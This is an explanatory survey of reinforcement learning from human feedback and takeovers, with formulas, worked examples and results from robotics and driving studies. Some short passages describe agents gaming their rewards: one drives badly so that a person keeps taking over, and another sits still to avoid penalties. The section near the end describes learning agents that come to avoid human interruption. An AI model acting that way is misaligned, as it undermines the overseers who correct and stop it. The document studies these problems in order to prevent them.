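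| Torque | Own probability | Feedback weight | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.192 | 0.87 |

The same advice has less effect when the agent's own policy strongly favours a different action. If the policy's probability for torque 0 rises to 0.98, leaving 0.01 for each of the others, two approvals of torque 1 raise its probability to only 14%. The teacher would need to give four net approvals to make torque 1 the most likely action.

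Griffith and colleagues compared the rules on small grid versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program as the teacher. The table shows the Pac-Man results. A value of zero means the agent earned the same reward over 300 episodes as an agent without feedback, and a negative value means it earned less.

| Feedback | Policy shaping | Action biasing | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, always correct | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
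| On 10% of actions, always correct | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 |
| On every action, 55% correct | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| On half of actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 |

Policy shaping never did real harm. Control sharing did badly with rare feedback, even though the feedback was always correct, because it can let very few labels completely determine the agent's choice. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 states and the same settings as before, action biasing and control sharing made almost no difference, while policy shaping still helped. Griffith and colleagues expect the other two methods would need new hand-tuned settings to do as well as they had in the smaller game.

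The comparison somewhat favored policy shaping, which was given the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings tuned on perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues therefore also tested wrong values of C. When C was set to 0.55 but the true value was 0.8, the feedback had hardly any effect. Setting C to 1.0 sped up learning in these games, though they warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy when feedback is rare.

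More seriously, the formula treats repeated mistakes as independent. If a teacher misunderstands the task and approves the wrong torque five times, the formula gives that torque a probability of 99.9% at C = 0.8.

### Policy shaping where no state repeats

Counting labels works only if the same state and action come up again, which almost never happens with a real pendulum. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the counts with a neural network. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, estimates the probability y that each action is right in a given state. When the teacher says "good", the network's loss is

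loss = −log(yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)),

and when the teacher says "bad", C and 1 − C change places.

This loss allows for the teacher's mistakes. Suppose C is 0.8 and 80% of the labels for an action in some region are "good". An ordinary classifier would converge to an estimate of 0.8, but one trained with this loss converges to 1, because a teacher who is right 80% of the time labels a right action "good" 80% of the time.

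The network may still overfit, so the program slowly narrows the range of the network's outputs to 0.5 ± 0.5αᵗ, where t is the time step and α is slightly below 1. Suppose the network gives torque 1 an estimate of 0.94 and the other two 0.06 each. Multiplying these estimates by the agent's own probabilities gives torque 1 a final probability of 87%. Once the range has narrowed to between 0.25 and 0.75, the same estimates give it 56%.

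Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm with continuous states and only five actions, using a program as the teacher. Averaged over 100 random settings, Deep Policy Shaping collected 16% more reward than an agent without feedback when every label was correct. With 75% correct labels the gain was about 4%, which was not significant, and with 60% there was no gain. At 60%, DQN-TAMER, a neural-network relative of Knox and Stone's methods, did 6% worse than the agent without feedback, but that ranking depends on tuning. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer account, reports that with the best settings for each method, DQN-TAMER was slightly ahead at 60%, though not significantly. The true C was again known, which it would not be with a human teacher.

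### Blending two continuous actions

Sheidlower, Short and Moore (2022), in *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, kept the actions continuous. Their method, CAIR, trains two policies, one on the teacher's "good" and "bad" and one on the task's reward. Each outputs a bell curve of possible actions. If μ_T is the mean of the teacher-trained policy and μ_E the mean of the reward-trained one, the agent draws its action from a bell curve centred on

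μ = wμ_T + (1 − w)μ_E, with w = min(tanh(KL), κ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The function tanh maps it to the range from 0 to 1, and κ is the most trust the agent can place in the teacher-trained policy. In the published formula, both distributions have the spread σ of the reward-trained policy, so KL is (μ_T − μ_E)² / (2σ²).

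In the running example, suppose the teacher-trained policy has mean 1 and the agent's own policy has mean 0, with σ = 0.5 and κ = 0.6. The KL divergence is then 2 and tanh(2) is about 0.96. This exceeds the cap κ, so w is 0.6 and the agent's torques centre on 0.6. If the teacher-trained policy's mean were 0.1 instead, w would be only 0.02 and that policy would have almost no effect on the agent's torques.

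The teacher's weight therefore grows with disagreement. It also grows as the reward-trained policy becomes more certain, because a smaller σ raises KL. This is the reverse of policy shaping, where a confident agent outweighs its teacher. It seems odd for an agent that should eventually rely on its own experience.

Averaging two good actions can also produce a bad one. A pendulum hanging at rest can start its swing in either direction, so torques of −2 and 2 are both good. If one policy outputs −2, the other outputs 2, and each gets half the weight, the average is 0 and the pendulum doesn't move.

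Sheidlower and colleagues tested CAIR with simple programs as teachers. In one task, a robot had to push a ball to one of four corners, and the program gave positive feedback whenever the robot pushed the ball. CAIR reached a 50% success rate in about 25 minutes, well ahead of the standard methods. In the other task, which involved a two-legged walker, CAIR learned faster than the other methods at first, but some of them later overtook it. Sheidlower and colleagues suspect this happened because the teacher kept giving positive feedback for any steady walk. The fixed cap may also have contributed, since the teacher-trained policy keeps its share of the action for as long as the two policies disagree.

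### PPMP's Q-filter

PPMP doesn't blend the actor's torque with the predictor's. The critic estimates the value of both, and the agent takes the one with the higher estimate:

a = argmax Q(s, a), for a in {actor's torque, predictor's torque}.

The agent compares the actions proposed by the actor and the predictor and takes the one with the higher Q-value, a rule Scholten and colleagues call the Q-filter. For example, if the actor proposes action 0, with a Q-value of −400, and the predictor proposes action 1, with a Q-value of −402, the agent takes action 0.

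An untrained critic's estimates are close to meaningless, so the filter stays off for the first 4,000 time steps, or 20 pendulum episodes. The predictor comes into use around step 1,500, and from then until step 4,000 the agent apparently follows it every time.

The critic may still not be ready when the delay ends. If torque 1 is the better choice but the critic underrates it, the filter rejects the predictor's torque, the agent rarely tries it, and the critic gets little data to correct the mistake. The comparison also favours the actor, because training moves the actor towards whichever torque the critic rates highest, even if the critic overrates it. The filter therefore chooses the predictor's torque mainly while the actor lags behind the critic. Scholten and colleagues rely on this lag, citing earlier work in which the critic learned faster than the actor whenever training succeeded.

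PPMP's selector adds the teacher's live correction after the filter has chosen an action, so pressing "more" raises the torque from 0 to at least 1, whatever the critic's estimates are. A bad critic can therefore suppress remembered advice, but a teacher who is watching can still correct the action by pressing again.

### What the PPMP experiments found

Scholten and colleagues tested PPMP on three simulated tasks: the pendulum, Mountain Car with a continuous driving force, and landing a spacecraft with a main engine and steering rockets. They compared it with a version without the predictor, with DDPG, which learns only from reward, and with D-COACH, which learns only from corrections. They ran each method ten times on each task, using the same ten random seeds.

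A program acted as the teacher. It compared the agent's action with that of a fully trained policy. When the two differed by more than an eighth of the action range, it signalled the direction of the difference with a probability that fell over time. For D-COACH, the researchers removed the threshold because that method doesn't assume one.

PPMP learned faster than DDPG and D-COACH and ended with higher returns in all three tasks, while DDPG and D-COACH each seemed to suit one task in particular. When some corrections pointed the wrong way, PPMP's final performance hardly suffered, but D-COACH failed once more than 10% were wrong. This is consistent with their designs, since only PPMP has a critic to evaluate corrections by their results.

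Three people aged 20 to 30 then replaced the program. They saw one demonstration of each algorithm, then did one practice run and four recorded runs. PPMP again learned quickly and reached high returns with less feedback than D-COACH, which failed despite receiving plenty. PPMP had some setbacks in Mountain Car, presumably because participants assumed after an early success that the agent had finished learning.

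The most informative test used a teacher that could fly the spacecraft but not land it. The agent learned to fly from the corrections and to land from the reward, which is 100 points for coming to rest and minus 100 for a crash. It finished about 100 points above what flying alone would earn. A teacher can apparently be useful without knowing how to finish the task, as long as the advice gets the agent to a point where it can learn the rest from the reward.

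These results are good evidence that an agent with both a reward and a teacher can beat an agent with only one of them. They are much weaker evidence that the Q-filter helps, because no competing method used both a reward and a teacher. A fairer comparison would have included a version of PPMP with a fixed schedule in place of the filter.

The human test is weaker still, because its twelve runs came from only three people, and each person's four runs are not independent. The runs show that PPMP can work with irregular human feedback, but not how often it would fail with other people. D-COACH's failure is also hard to generalise from, because it had learned car racing from an experienced teacher. All three tasks were simulations with one or two action dimensions, and Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that PPMP works in the real world.

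### Shifting the weight from teacher to reward

Other designs reduce the teacher's influence on a schedule. Knox and Stone shrank β after each episode in their first experiments, Deep Policy Shaping narrows its range, and CueLearner stops refining actions after a set number of episodes. These schedules run at the same speed whether the agent is learning well or badly.

Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2024), in *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals*, tied the shift to the agent's results. Their rule doesn't choose between actions. It sets how strongly each source of learning changes the actor, which trains on the combined loss

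J = zJ_RL + λ(1 − z)J_IL.

J_RL is DDPG's usual actor loss, J_IL is the error in imitating the teacher's actions or corrected actions, and z is the success rate over the last 100 episodes. At the start z is 0, so the agent only imitates. If z reaches 1, the agent learns only from reward.

The factor λ corrects for the different scales of the two losses. A critic's estimates might be in the hundreds while the squared error between two torques is below 1, so without λ, z would mean very little. The program compares the sizes of the two gradients at the actor's last layer and adjusts λ to make them roughly equal. As a result, when the reward and the teacher's advice push the actor in opposite directions, the advice tends to prevail until about half of recent episodes succeed.

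Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A path-following program with access to a map served as the teacher, giving either complete actions or "more" and "less" for speed and turning. The table shows each method's average success in a new environment over eight training runs.

| What the agent learned from | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reward only (DDPG) | 85% |
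| Complete actions only | 84% |
| Relative corrections only | 63% |
| Reward and complete actions | 96% |
| Reward and relative corrections | 90% |

The agent with reward and complete actions also needed only about a quarter of the experience to match DDPG's success rate in training. When the researchers removed two helpful terms from the reward, DDPG failed to converge in some runs, while both combined versions still succeeded almost every time. A physical robot trained with complete actions reached its target in all 29 trials. The gain from relative corrections is less certain, since DDPG's results varied widely between runs.

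With one success rate for the whole task, an agent that succeeds in 95% of episodes gives the teacher's advice almost no weight, even in the few situations where the agent still fails. Knox and Stone's traces would handle these situations better because they are local.

The rule can also keep an agent imitating an incomplete teacher. Suppose the spacecraft were trained under this rule with the teacher that can't land, and only landings counted as successes. Imitation alone would produce no landings, so z would stay at 0 and the reward would never affect the actor. Exploration noise might produce a few landings, but the agent would still spend most of its training copying the teacher.

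### Shared autonomy, the reverse arrangement

In all these systems, the person advises and the agent is meant to act alone eventually. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) reverses the roles. The user flies the craft, and the agent changes the user's action only when that action seems bad enough. The user is necessary because only they know the goal, such as where to land.

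The agent first shifts its Q-values so that the worst action scores 0:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − min Q.

It accepts every action with

Q′(s, a) ≥ (1 − α)Q′(s, a*),

where a* is the action it rates best, and executes the accepted action closest to the user's. The tolerance α runs from 0, where the agent decides everything, to 1, where the user does.

In the running example, actions −1, 0 and 1 have shifted values of 0, 4 and 2. If α is 0.6, an action needs a shifted value of at least 1.6, so the agent accepts a user's request for action 1. If α is 0.3, the minimum is 2.8, and the agent applies action 0 instead. If the user asks for action −1, the agent applies action 0 in both cases.

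Twelve people played a version of the lander game with discrete controls, with and without the agent's help. All twelve landed more often and crashed less often with help, at α = 0.6. The teams landed more often than the agent alone, which couldn't observe the landing site, but also crashed more often. Some players thought the agent was inconsistent and stabilised the craft too much, which slowed the descent.

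Four people also flew a physical quadrotor, which had to land on a pad with its camera pointing at an object that only the pilot knew. They did much better with the agent's help. But α was 1 while they pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so pilot and agent took turns, and the experiment did not test how the filter handles doubtful commands.

### How the rules compare

The rules differ in whether a person can see the effect of a signal and whether the agent can become better than its teacher.

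| Rule | Does one signal always have a visible effect? | Can the agent surpass the teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | No, the bias must first exceed the gap in Q-values | Yes, as the bias fades |
| Control sharing | No, the agent follows the advice only some of the time | Yes, as β fades |
| Policy shaping | No, but it changes the odds | Yes, once its own certainty outweighs the labels |
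| CAIR | No, a network has to learn from it first | Doubtful while the teacher-trained policy keeps its share |
| PPMP | Yes for a live press, unless the action is already at its limit | Yes, as in the landing test |
| Performance-based modulation | No, it acts through training | Yes, if imitation brings some success |
| Shared autonomy | No, only if the action is within the tolerance | It still needs the user to supply the goal |

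Letting teachers see the effects of their advice matters for its quality as well as for their mood. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, argue that quick responses help trainers learn how to teach. Reddy and colleagues similarly argue that pilots need to see what their commands do to improve them. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) argues that tests with simulated feedback overlook frustration, and presents a method for spoken advice that could outperform policy shaping in an experiment with people. Most of the results above don't account for teachers becoming frustrated or losing interest, because a simulated teacher gives feedback at a set rate regardless of how the agent responds.

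The hardest case is when the agent and the teacher are both wrong. Suppose the right torque in the example is −1, which both rank last. Under policy shaping, the agent tries it 2% of the time. Under CAIR, which centres its torques on 0.6, the agent goes that low less than once in a thousand draws. Under action biasing, the agent can find −1 only through random exploration, and the feedback still biases the agent against it afterwards. The Q-value of −1 has to rise from −404 to above −397.2 before the agent prefers it, with β at 2.4.

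PPMP and shared autonomy differ in whether a teacher who changes their mind can get the agent to try the new action. In PPMP, a single press of "less" takes the torque from 0 to −1 or below, and the critic learns from the result. In shared autonomy, the agent blocks −1 at any tolerance below 1 because that action has the lowest estimated value. The agent follows the same rule during training, so a user who has worked out the right action can't show it to the agent in that state until the estimate changes for some other reason.

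## What changes when the person takes the controls

A teacher who takes over sets the action directly, regardless of the agent's estimates. If they have worked out that the right torque is −1, they apply −1, and the agent's proposal has no effect until they let go. Much of the work on physical robots in 2025 and 2026 uses takeover, often through a SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes and twists to move the robot's hand. The agent gets whole movements that work instead of hints about a direction. But somebody has to be able to perform the movement, and nobody finds out where the agent's own action would have led.

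### The basic loop

Many of these systems build on HIL-SERL or compare themselves with it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* introduced it, and *Science Robotics* published the work in 2025. Training goes as follows:

1. The operator steers the robot for about five minutes to collect some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns from these to recognise success in camera images. It then supplies the reward, which is 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise.
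2. The operator performs the task 20 to 30 times, and the program stores these runs in a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises. The operator watches and takes over when it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from.
4. The program stores the agent's own steps in an ordinary replay buffer and the operator's steps in both buffers.
5. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer, and the critic and actor learn from it off-policy.

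Because of the even split, human steps make up at least half of every batch, including late in training, when takeovers are rare. *ReF-HIL* also starts from 20 demonstrations and takes corrections through a SpaceMouse.

The table shows the tasks in which the operator could take over during training. The last column is for a robot that imitated the operator, with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. Each rate comes from 100 attempts.

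| Task | Training time | HIL-SERL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 100% | 29% |
| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 100% | 79% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 100% | 26% |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 100% | 95% |
| Three steps of a shelf assembly | 1 to 2 h each | 100% | 35% to 79% |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 100% | 41% |
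| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 100% | 79% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 100% | 2% |

In a further test, the robot had 200 demonstrations to learn from, ten times the usual number, but no takeovers. It inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard, so the extra demonstrations couldn't replace corrections made at the moment of failure.

Two other tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, were too fast for anyone to step in usefully. The robot learned them from demonstrations and its own practice, and reached a 100% success rate on both.

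The robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. The HIL-SERL paper warns against long takeovers that repeatedly carry the task through to success, because the critic then overestimates the values and training can become unstable. The overestimation probably occurs because, in the critic's training data, the reward follows states from which only the operator could have succeeded.

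### Imitating the takeovers

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) developed HG-DAgger, the imitation method in the table, to fix a problem with an earlier method, DAgger. At every time step, DAgger makes a weighted random choice between the expert's action and the agent's. A person driving a car this way feels a lag between the wheel and the car, and may start to overcorrect. In HG-DAgger, the person takes control when they see fit and keeps it until they hand it back. The agent trains by copying only what the person did while in control.

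Kelly and colleagues tested DAgger and HG-DAgger on weaving a car between parked vehicles. Each agent started with 10,000 recorded human actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the agent had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect the lag had spoiled the person's steering by then.

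HG-DAgger cannot detect when a copied movement doesn't work. This matters little if the operator's movements are good, but on a humanoid robot they often aren't. *ROVE* (2026) describes takeovers on a robot with 50 joint and hand values to control. The operator wears motion-capture equipment and must first match the robot's posture. Even skilled operators hesitated just after taking over, pulled the hand back or needed time to adapt. Training with HG-DAgger on these takeovers made the robot worse at both wiping a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, and it often hesitated as its operators had.

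*ROVE* deals with this by splitting each takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. A critic learns which stretches made progress, and the policy learns to favour them. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task.

### Using only the fact that someone stepped in

If the operator's actions are unreliable, a designer can ignore them and train the agent only on the decision to take over. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this decision as the reward. The agent's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and everything else gets 0. With a discount rate of 0.99, an action that leads to a takeover 10 steps later has a value of about −0.90, and one that leads to a takeover 100 steps later has a value of about −0.37. The critic can therefore assign lower values to the earlier actions that led to the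 takeover, even though only one step is penalized.

The operator now has to recognise trouble but doesn't need to be good at getting out of it, so the agent can become better than the operator. But the reward doesn't depend on finishing the task, so an agent that sits still gets a return of 0, the best possible, unless the operator also steps in when it stalls. An operator who takes over too early also penalises an action that was fine.

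Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use both actions at the moment of takeover, the person's a_h and the rejected one a_n. They don't need a reward. Instead, they train the critic to give the two actions fixed values:

loss = (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².

A second loss spreads these values to steps where nobody intervened by pulling Q(s, a) towards γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the best action in the next state. With γ = 0.99, if the person's action in the next state is worth 1, the action that led there is worth 0.99.

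The program can't simply give a reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for the rejected ones, because a rejected action never happened and so has no next state from which to compute a target. With only the +1, the agent does best by driving badly so that the person keeps taking over. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent learned nothing useful.

In a driving simulator, the agent reached its destination in 86% of test drives after 40,000 steps, of which a person had driven 14,600. HG-DAgger's success rate was 4.5% after 51,000 steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with access to the simulator's reward reached 69% to 82%, depending on the algorithm, after a million steps. Human drivers reached 97%. The method trains the agent to drive as they do, so it has no obvious way to surpass them. Adding the simulator's reward didn't help, possibly because it rewarded something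 slightly different from what the drivers wanted.

### A gate that compares the person with the agent

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a takeover as a preference for one action over another, and a gate sets how much that preference counts. As in HIL-SERL, a critic and an actor learn from both the agent's steps and the person's, with a reward of 1 for success. For each takeover, the program also stores the rejected action. It then uses two losses to train the gate β(s), a network whose output is between 0 and 1.

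In states with a takeover, the gate learns to match a target:

β_target = σ(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_policy)),

where a_policy is what the agent would do now, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is (β − β_target)². In states from the agent's own practice, the loss is β², which pushes the gate towards 0.

The gate then scales a third loss, which trains the actor:

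loss = β(s) × (‖a − a_human‖ − ‖a − a_rejected‖).

Here, a is the current policy's action. The program weights this loss by a constant and uses it alongside the usual actor loss, which raises the critic's estimate.

If a pendulum agent proposed a torque of 0.4 before the teacher took over and applied 1.2, the expression in brackets in the third loss is 0.8 for any torque up to 0.4, falls steadily to −0.8 at 1.2, and stays there for higher torques. The loss therefore pushes a torque of 0.8 upwards but doesn't pull 1.6 back down. With a single torque, the takeover works much like pressing "more", except that it has no effect above 1.2. If the policy has drifted below 0.4, the loss doesn't push it back up.

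Mo and colleagues intend the guidance to weaken once the agent's action is as good as the person's, but the target alone weakens it only partly. If the critic rates the two actions equally, the target is σ(0) = 0.5. Apart from a bonus for varied actions, the Q-values in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. Most of the weakening must therefore come from the β² loss. The two losses balance at half the target if a kind of state is equally common in takeovers and in unassisted practice, and at a quarter of the target if it is three times as common in practice.

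Mo and colleagues trained a Franka robot arm on three tasks: pressing a bell from above, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag. The table shows success without human help. The SiLRI method also imitates the takeovers, more strongly in some states than in others.

| Method | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| Proxy Value Propagation, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
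| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |

OHP-RL's lead over SiLRI in the first sandbag test, 68% success against 66%, is too small to mean much. The gap was wider in a second test, where the operators moved the arm away from danger without trying to bring it closer to the goal. Success fell to 52% with OHP-RL and to 30% with SiLRI. An agent that copies such a takeover learns to retreat, whereas OHP-RL can weigh the retreat against the reward.

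The evidence for the gate's formula is weaker. On the bell task, a weight of 0.5 in every state cut success to 76%. With a gate whose targets were 0.5 in takeover states and 0 elsewhere, the robot still succeeded every time, but took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Limiting the guidance to states like those where someone had stepped in apparently mattered most. Comparing Q-values made the robot faster, but Mo and colleagues tested this only on their easiest task.

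### Strict where corrections agree, loose where they vary

A single gate treats every part of an action the same way, but a person may correct some parts more consistently than others. In *BEE* (2026), Zhao, Yan and colleagues measured corrections to a seven-joint arm plugging in a phone charger. The spread of the corrections was about three times as large in the most variable joint as in the most consistent one.

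Their robot starts from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. This model stays frozen. A correction model learns to predict how a person would change each proposed movement, and gives a mean and a standard deviation σᵢ for every dimension i. A small policy then adjusts the proposal to raise the critic's estimate, subject to the constraint

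(1/D) × Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ 0.3,

where D is the number of dimensions and â is the predicted corrected action.

With two dimensions whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5, a policy that departs from the prediction in only one dimension may do so by up to 0.08 in the first or 0.39 in the second. The program enforces this limit with a penalty that grows in states where the policy keeps breaking it, so the policy can still exceed the limit at times.

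Each method had the same amount of robot time, with 90 episodes on each real task and 45 on the simulated one. RLT, a competing method, also learns from takeovers on top of the frozen model.

| Task | Frozen model alone | RLT | BEE | Steps under human control with BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a charger | 90% | 58% | 100% | 12% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% | 17% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% | 65% |
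| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% | 27% |

On the charger task, Zhao and colleagues also used DAgger to train the pretrained model to imitate the corrections, and success dropped from 90% to 63%. HIL-SERL scored 0% on the snack and bowl tasks, and the operator had to hold the controls more than 90% of the time. It starts without a pretrained policy, and these tasks last far longer than the 2-to-14-second tasks on which it reached 100%. Takeovers alone therefore don't make a long task learnable in a few dozen episodes.

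BEE treats consistency as a sign that a correction matters, so an operator who makes the same mistake every time would produce a tight constraint around that mistake. Corrections can also vary because a movement is difficult, even when it's important, and this produces a constraint that is too loose. The critic can compensate for a loose constraint because it has more influence there, but a tight constraint around a mistake limits what the critic can fix.

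### Letting a program decide when to step in

All these systems need an operator who watches throughout. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan give that job to a second learning program, the gating agent. When it requests help, the person says whether the request was justified, drives for a fixed number of steps, and then says whether this takeover went better than their previous one. The gating agent learns from both answers. The driving agent doesn't copy the person. As in RLIF, it receives a reward of −1 for the action before each takeover.

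Students who hardly knew the driving simulator trained agents with this method, AGSA, while the experimenters added random delays to the controls. After 20,000 steps, AGSA's agents reached their destination in 40% of test drives, compared with 19% for RLIF and 17% for Proxy Value Propagation. Peng and colleagues had reported 86% for Proxy Value Propagation. Their agents had twice as many steps, but the delays and the inexperienced drivers probably account for some of the difference.

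The students had to pay attention during 40% of the steps with AGSA and during all of them with Proxy Value Propagation and RLIF. On a five-point scale, they rated the concentration required at 1.6 for AGSA, 4.5 for Proxy Value Propagation and 4.7 for RLIF. They rated their anxiety at 2.0, 3.5 and 4.3 respectively. Another method in which the program requests help, but which doesn't require these judgements, scored 2.0 for concentration and 2.2 for anxiety, so AGSA's lower ratings seem to come mainly from not having to watch constantly.

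*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also hands most of the correcting to a program. The program estimates how close the robot is to success and steps in when this estimate stops rising for a while. A single low estimate doesn't trigger it, because a robot often has to pass through awkward positions to make progress. The program then searches a memory of past takeovers for a similar failure, finds a promising state that followed it, and steers the robot towards a similar one.

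In five tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, which Deng and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 8.6%. With 20 test attempts per task, that difference could be due to chance. The share of human control also appears to exclude the earlier takeovers that filled the memory.

In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on a partly different set of tasks. That method matched HIL-SERL's average success rate of 84%, again with much less human control (19% against 54%). Their own version, which keeps learning when to intervene and when to hand back control, reached 90% with people in control for 0.8% of the steps.

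However, automated controllers or people were still in charge for 56% of the steps. One controller steers back towards a recorded demonstration, and another follows a task-specific plan built from estimated object positions. With neither this second controller nor human help, the robot failed completely in both tasks used for this test. Much of the operator's work has therefore moved from the training session to preparing for it. The agent did become more independent over time, and its share of control rose from 36% to 91% while it learned to transfer a ring.

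### Takeover beside lighter feedback

None of these takeover studies includes a group of teachers who could only press "more" or "less". In the direct comparisons described earlier, Pan and colleagues' expert had to intervene less with fading nudges than with takeovers, but in only two tasks. Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar's robot did somewhat better with complete actions than with relative corrections, but a program rather than a person gave both. Any comparison of takeovers and nudges by ordinary people therefore has to draw on separate experiments.

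Taking over requires more skill than correcting the agent. Peng and colleagues say their method doesn't apply where people can't demonstrate the task, and even experts can struggle, as the humanoid operators did. Relative corrections suit a teacher who can see what is wrong but couldn't do the task by hand, like the novices whose TIPS agents outperformed their own keyboard control. On a robot arm, though, a SpaceMouse can make takeover easier, because the operator moves the robot's hand where it should go, while a teacher who corrects joint torques has to work out which joint is at fault.

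In an emergency, takeover is better. If the pendulum agent applies −2 when it should apply 2, PPMP's smallest correction brings the torque only to −1, while a teacher at the controls can apply 2 at once. But takeover is safe only when the person can spot danger and react in time, and Kelly and colleagues rule out their method where people can't.

In the driving experiments, Peng and colleagues counted about 77 crashes during training with a person, against 1,740 for the same base algorithm without one. Much of that reduction came from finishing training 25 times sooner, since the crash rates were similar, at 1.9 per thousand steps with a person and 1.7 without. The rate without a person probably understates how often the unaided agent crashed at a comparable stage, because it includes the later steps of a long run, when the agent had presumably improved.

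Both kinds of teacher have to watch, but the operator who can take over is also responsible for what happens. Xue and colleagues give this responsibility as one reason for these operators' higher anxiety. Random exploration makes the job harder. When Peng and colleagues used a policy with random actions, people struggled to respond to its swerving. In a second driving simulator, the agent completed 40% of its route with random actions and 92% without them, although people had driven almost twice as many steps with the random policy. Peng and colleagues therefore removed the randomness, so the agent explores less on its own.

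A takeover shows the size of the right action as well as its direction, while a button press shows only the direction. But a takeover also sets every dimension of the action at once, including those the operator had no opinion about, and a learner that copies the action copies those values too. BEE tries to infer afterwards which dimensions mattered. This inference isn't needed when a teacher presses "more" for one dimension, because the press identifies the dimension.

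During a takeover the agent has no control over the robot. How far it can depart from the operator's behavior afterwards depends on the learning rule. In the ten HIL-SERL tasks with live takeovers, the robots that only imitated their operators took about 10 seconds to complete a task. The robots that also learned from the reward took 5.6 seconds, because a discounted reward is worth more the sooner it arrives.

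## What the agent learns from being corrected

When a teacher changes an action and the task then goes well, the learning program has to credit either the action the agent proposed or the one the robot executed. Suppose a delivery robot drives along a hallway and down a ramp to its dock. On the ramp, "fast" tips the robot over and ends the episode with no reward, while "slow" reaches the dock and earns 1. The agent proposes "fast" every time, and the teacher always changes it to "slow". If all estimates start at 0, the agent ends up with these:

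| Action the program stores | Estimate for "fast" | Estimate for "slow" | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 1 | 0 (no data) | Fast |
| Executed | 0 (no data) | 1 | Slow |

If the agent proposes "fast" and the teacher replaces it with "slow", crediting the result to the proposal teaches the agent that "fast" leads to the dock. That is true only while the teacher is there, so the agent relies on the teacher's corrections and will tip over on its first trip alone. Crediting the executed action instead teaches the agent what "slow" does, which stays true after the teacher leaves.

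PPMP and HIL-SERL both store the executed action, so the agent gets no data about the action it proposed when the teacher changes it. If an untrained critic assigned "fast" a value of 1.5, the agent would keep proposing it, the teacher would keep changing it, and nothing in the buffer would directly lower the estimate.

A penalty can fill this gap. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared ways of storing transitions when a program, not a person, overrides unsafe actions. Lowering the reward whenever the program changed the action worked best, though according to the paper the penalty may need careful tuning elsewhere. Storing the executed action helped when the program replaced the agent's proposed action with a nearby safe one, but hurt when it substituted a completely different action. The paper recommends storing the executed action only for off-policy methods.

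### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, which earns nothing. If we ignore the time it takes to go out, outdoor work is worth 1 without interruptions and 0.5 with them. A robot that learns from the interrupted results will therefore stay inside, although its designers want it to go out.

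Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, so that it doesn't count as part of the task. The robot's actions come from the mixture

θI(s) × π_int(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a | s),

where π is the agent's own policy and π_int is the behaviour imposed during an interruption. I(s) is 1 if, for example, someone has pressed the stop button, and θ is the probability that the press then takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, with endless training, its own policy approaches the best policy for a world in which nobody ever interrupts it again.

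Whether an agent has this property depends on the target it uses to train its Q-values. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic algorithms, use

Q-learning: y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

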